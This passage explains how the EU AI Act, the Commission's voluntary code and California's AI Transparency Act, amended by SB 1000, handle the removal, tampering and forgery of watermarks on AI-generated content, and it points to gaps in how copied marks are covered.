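European and Californian law address the removal of marks more directly than forgery. The EU's AI Act, whose marking duty has covered older generators as well as new ones since 2 December 2026, requires marks to be robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. It doesn't mention forgery, but in its voluntary code the European Commission asks signatories to test their marks against copying as well as removal, and to assess whether their checks can detect marks altered to misrepresent where content came from. The code judges a company's marks together,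 so a signed manifest can make up for a watermark that is easy to copy. When California's AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August, its hidden marks only had to be extraordinarily difficult to remove. An amendment of 30 September, SB 1000, requires them to be extraordinarily difficult "to remove or tamper with", according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). The amendment also extends the Act to generators with fewer than a million users and drops the duty to offer a visible label. Further duties follow for large platforms in January 2027 and for makers of cameras and recorders in January 2028, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). "Tamper with" clearly covers changing a genuine mark, but less clearly covers copying one onto somebody else's photograph, and the European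 code sets no limit on how many copied marks a check may accept.
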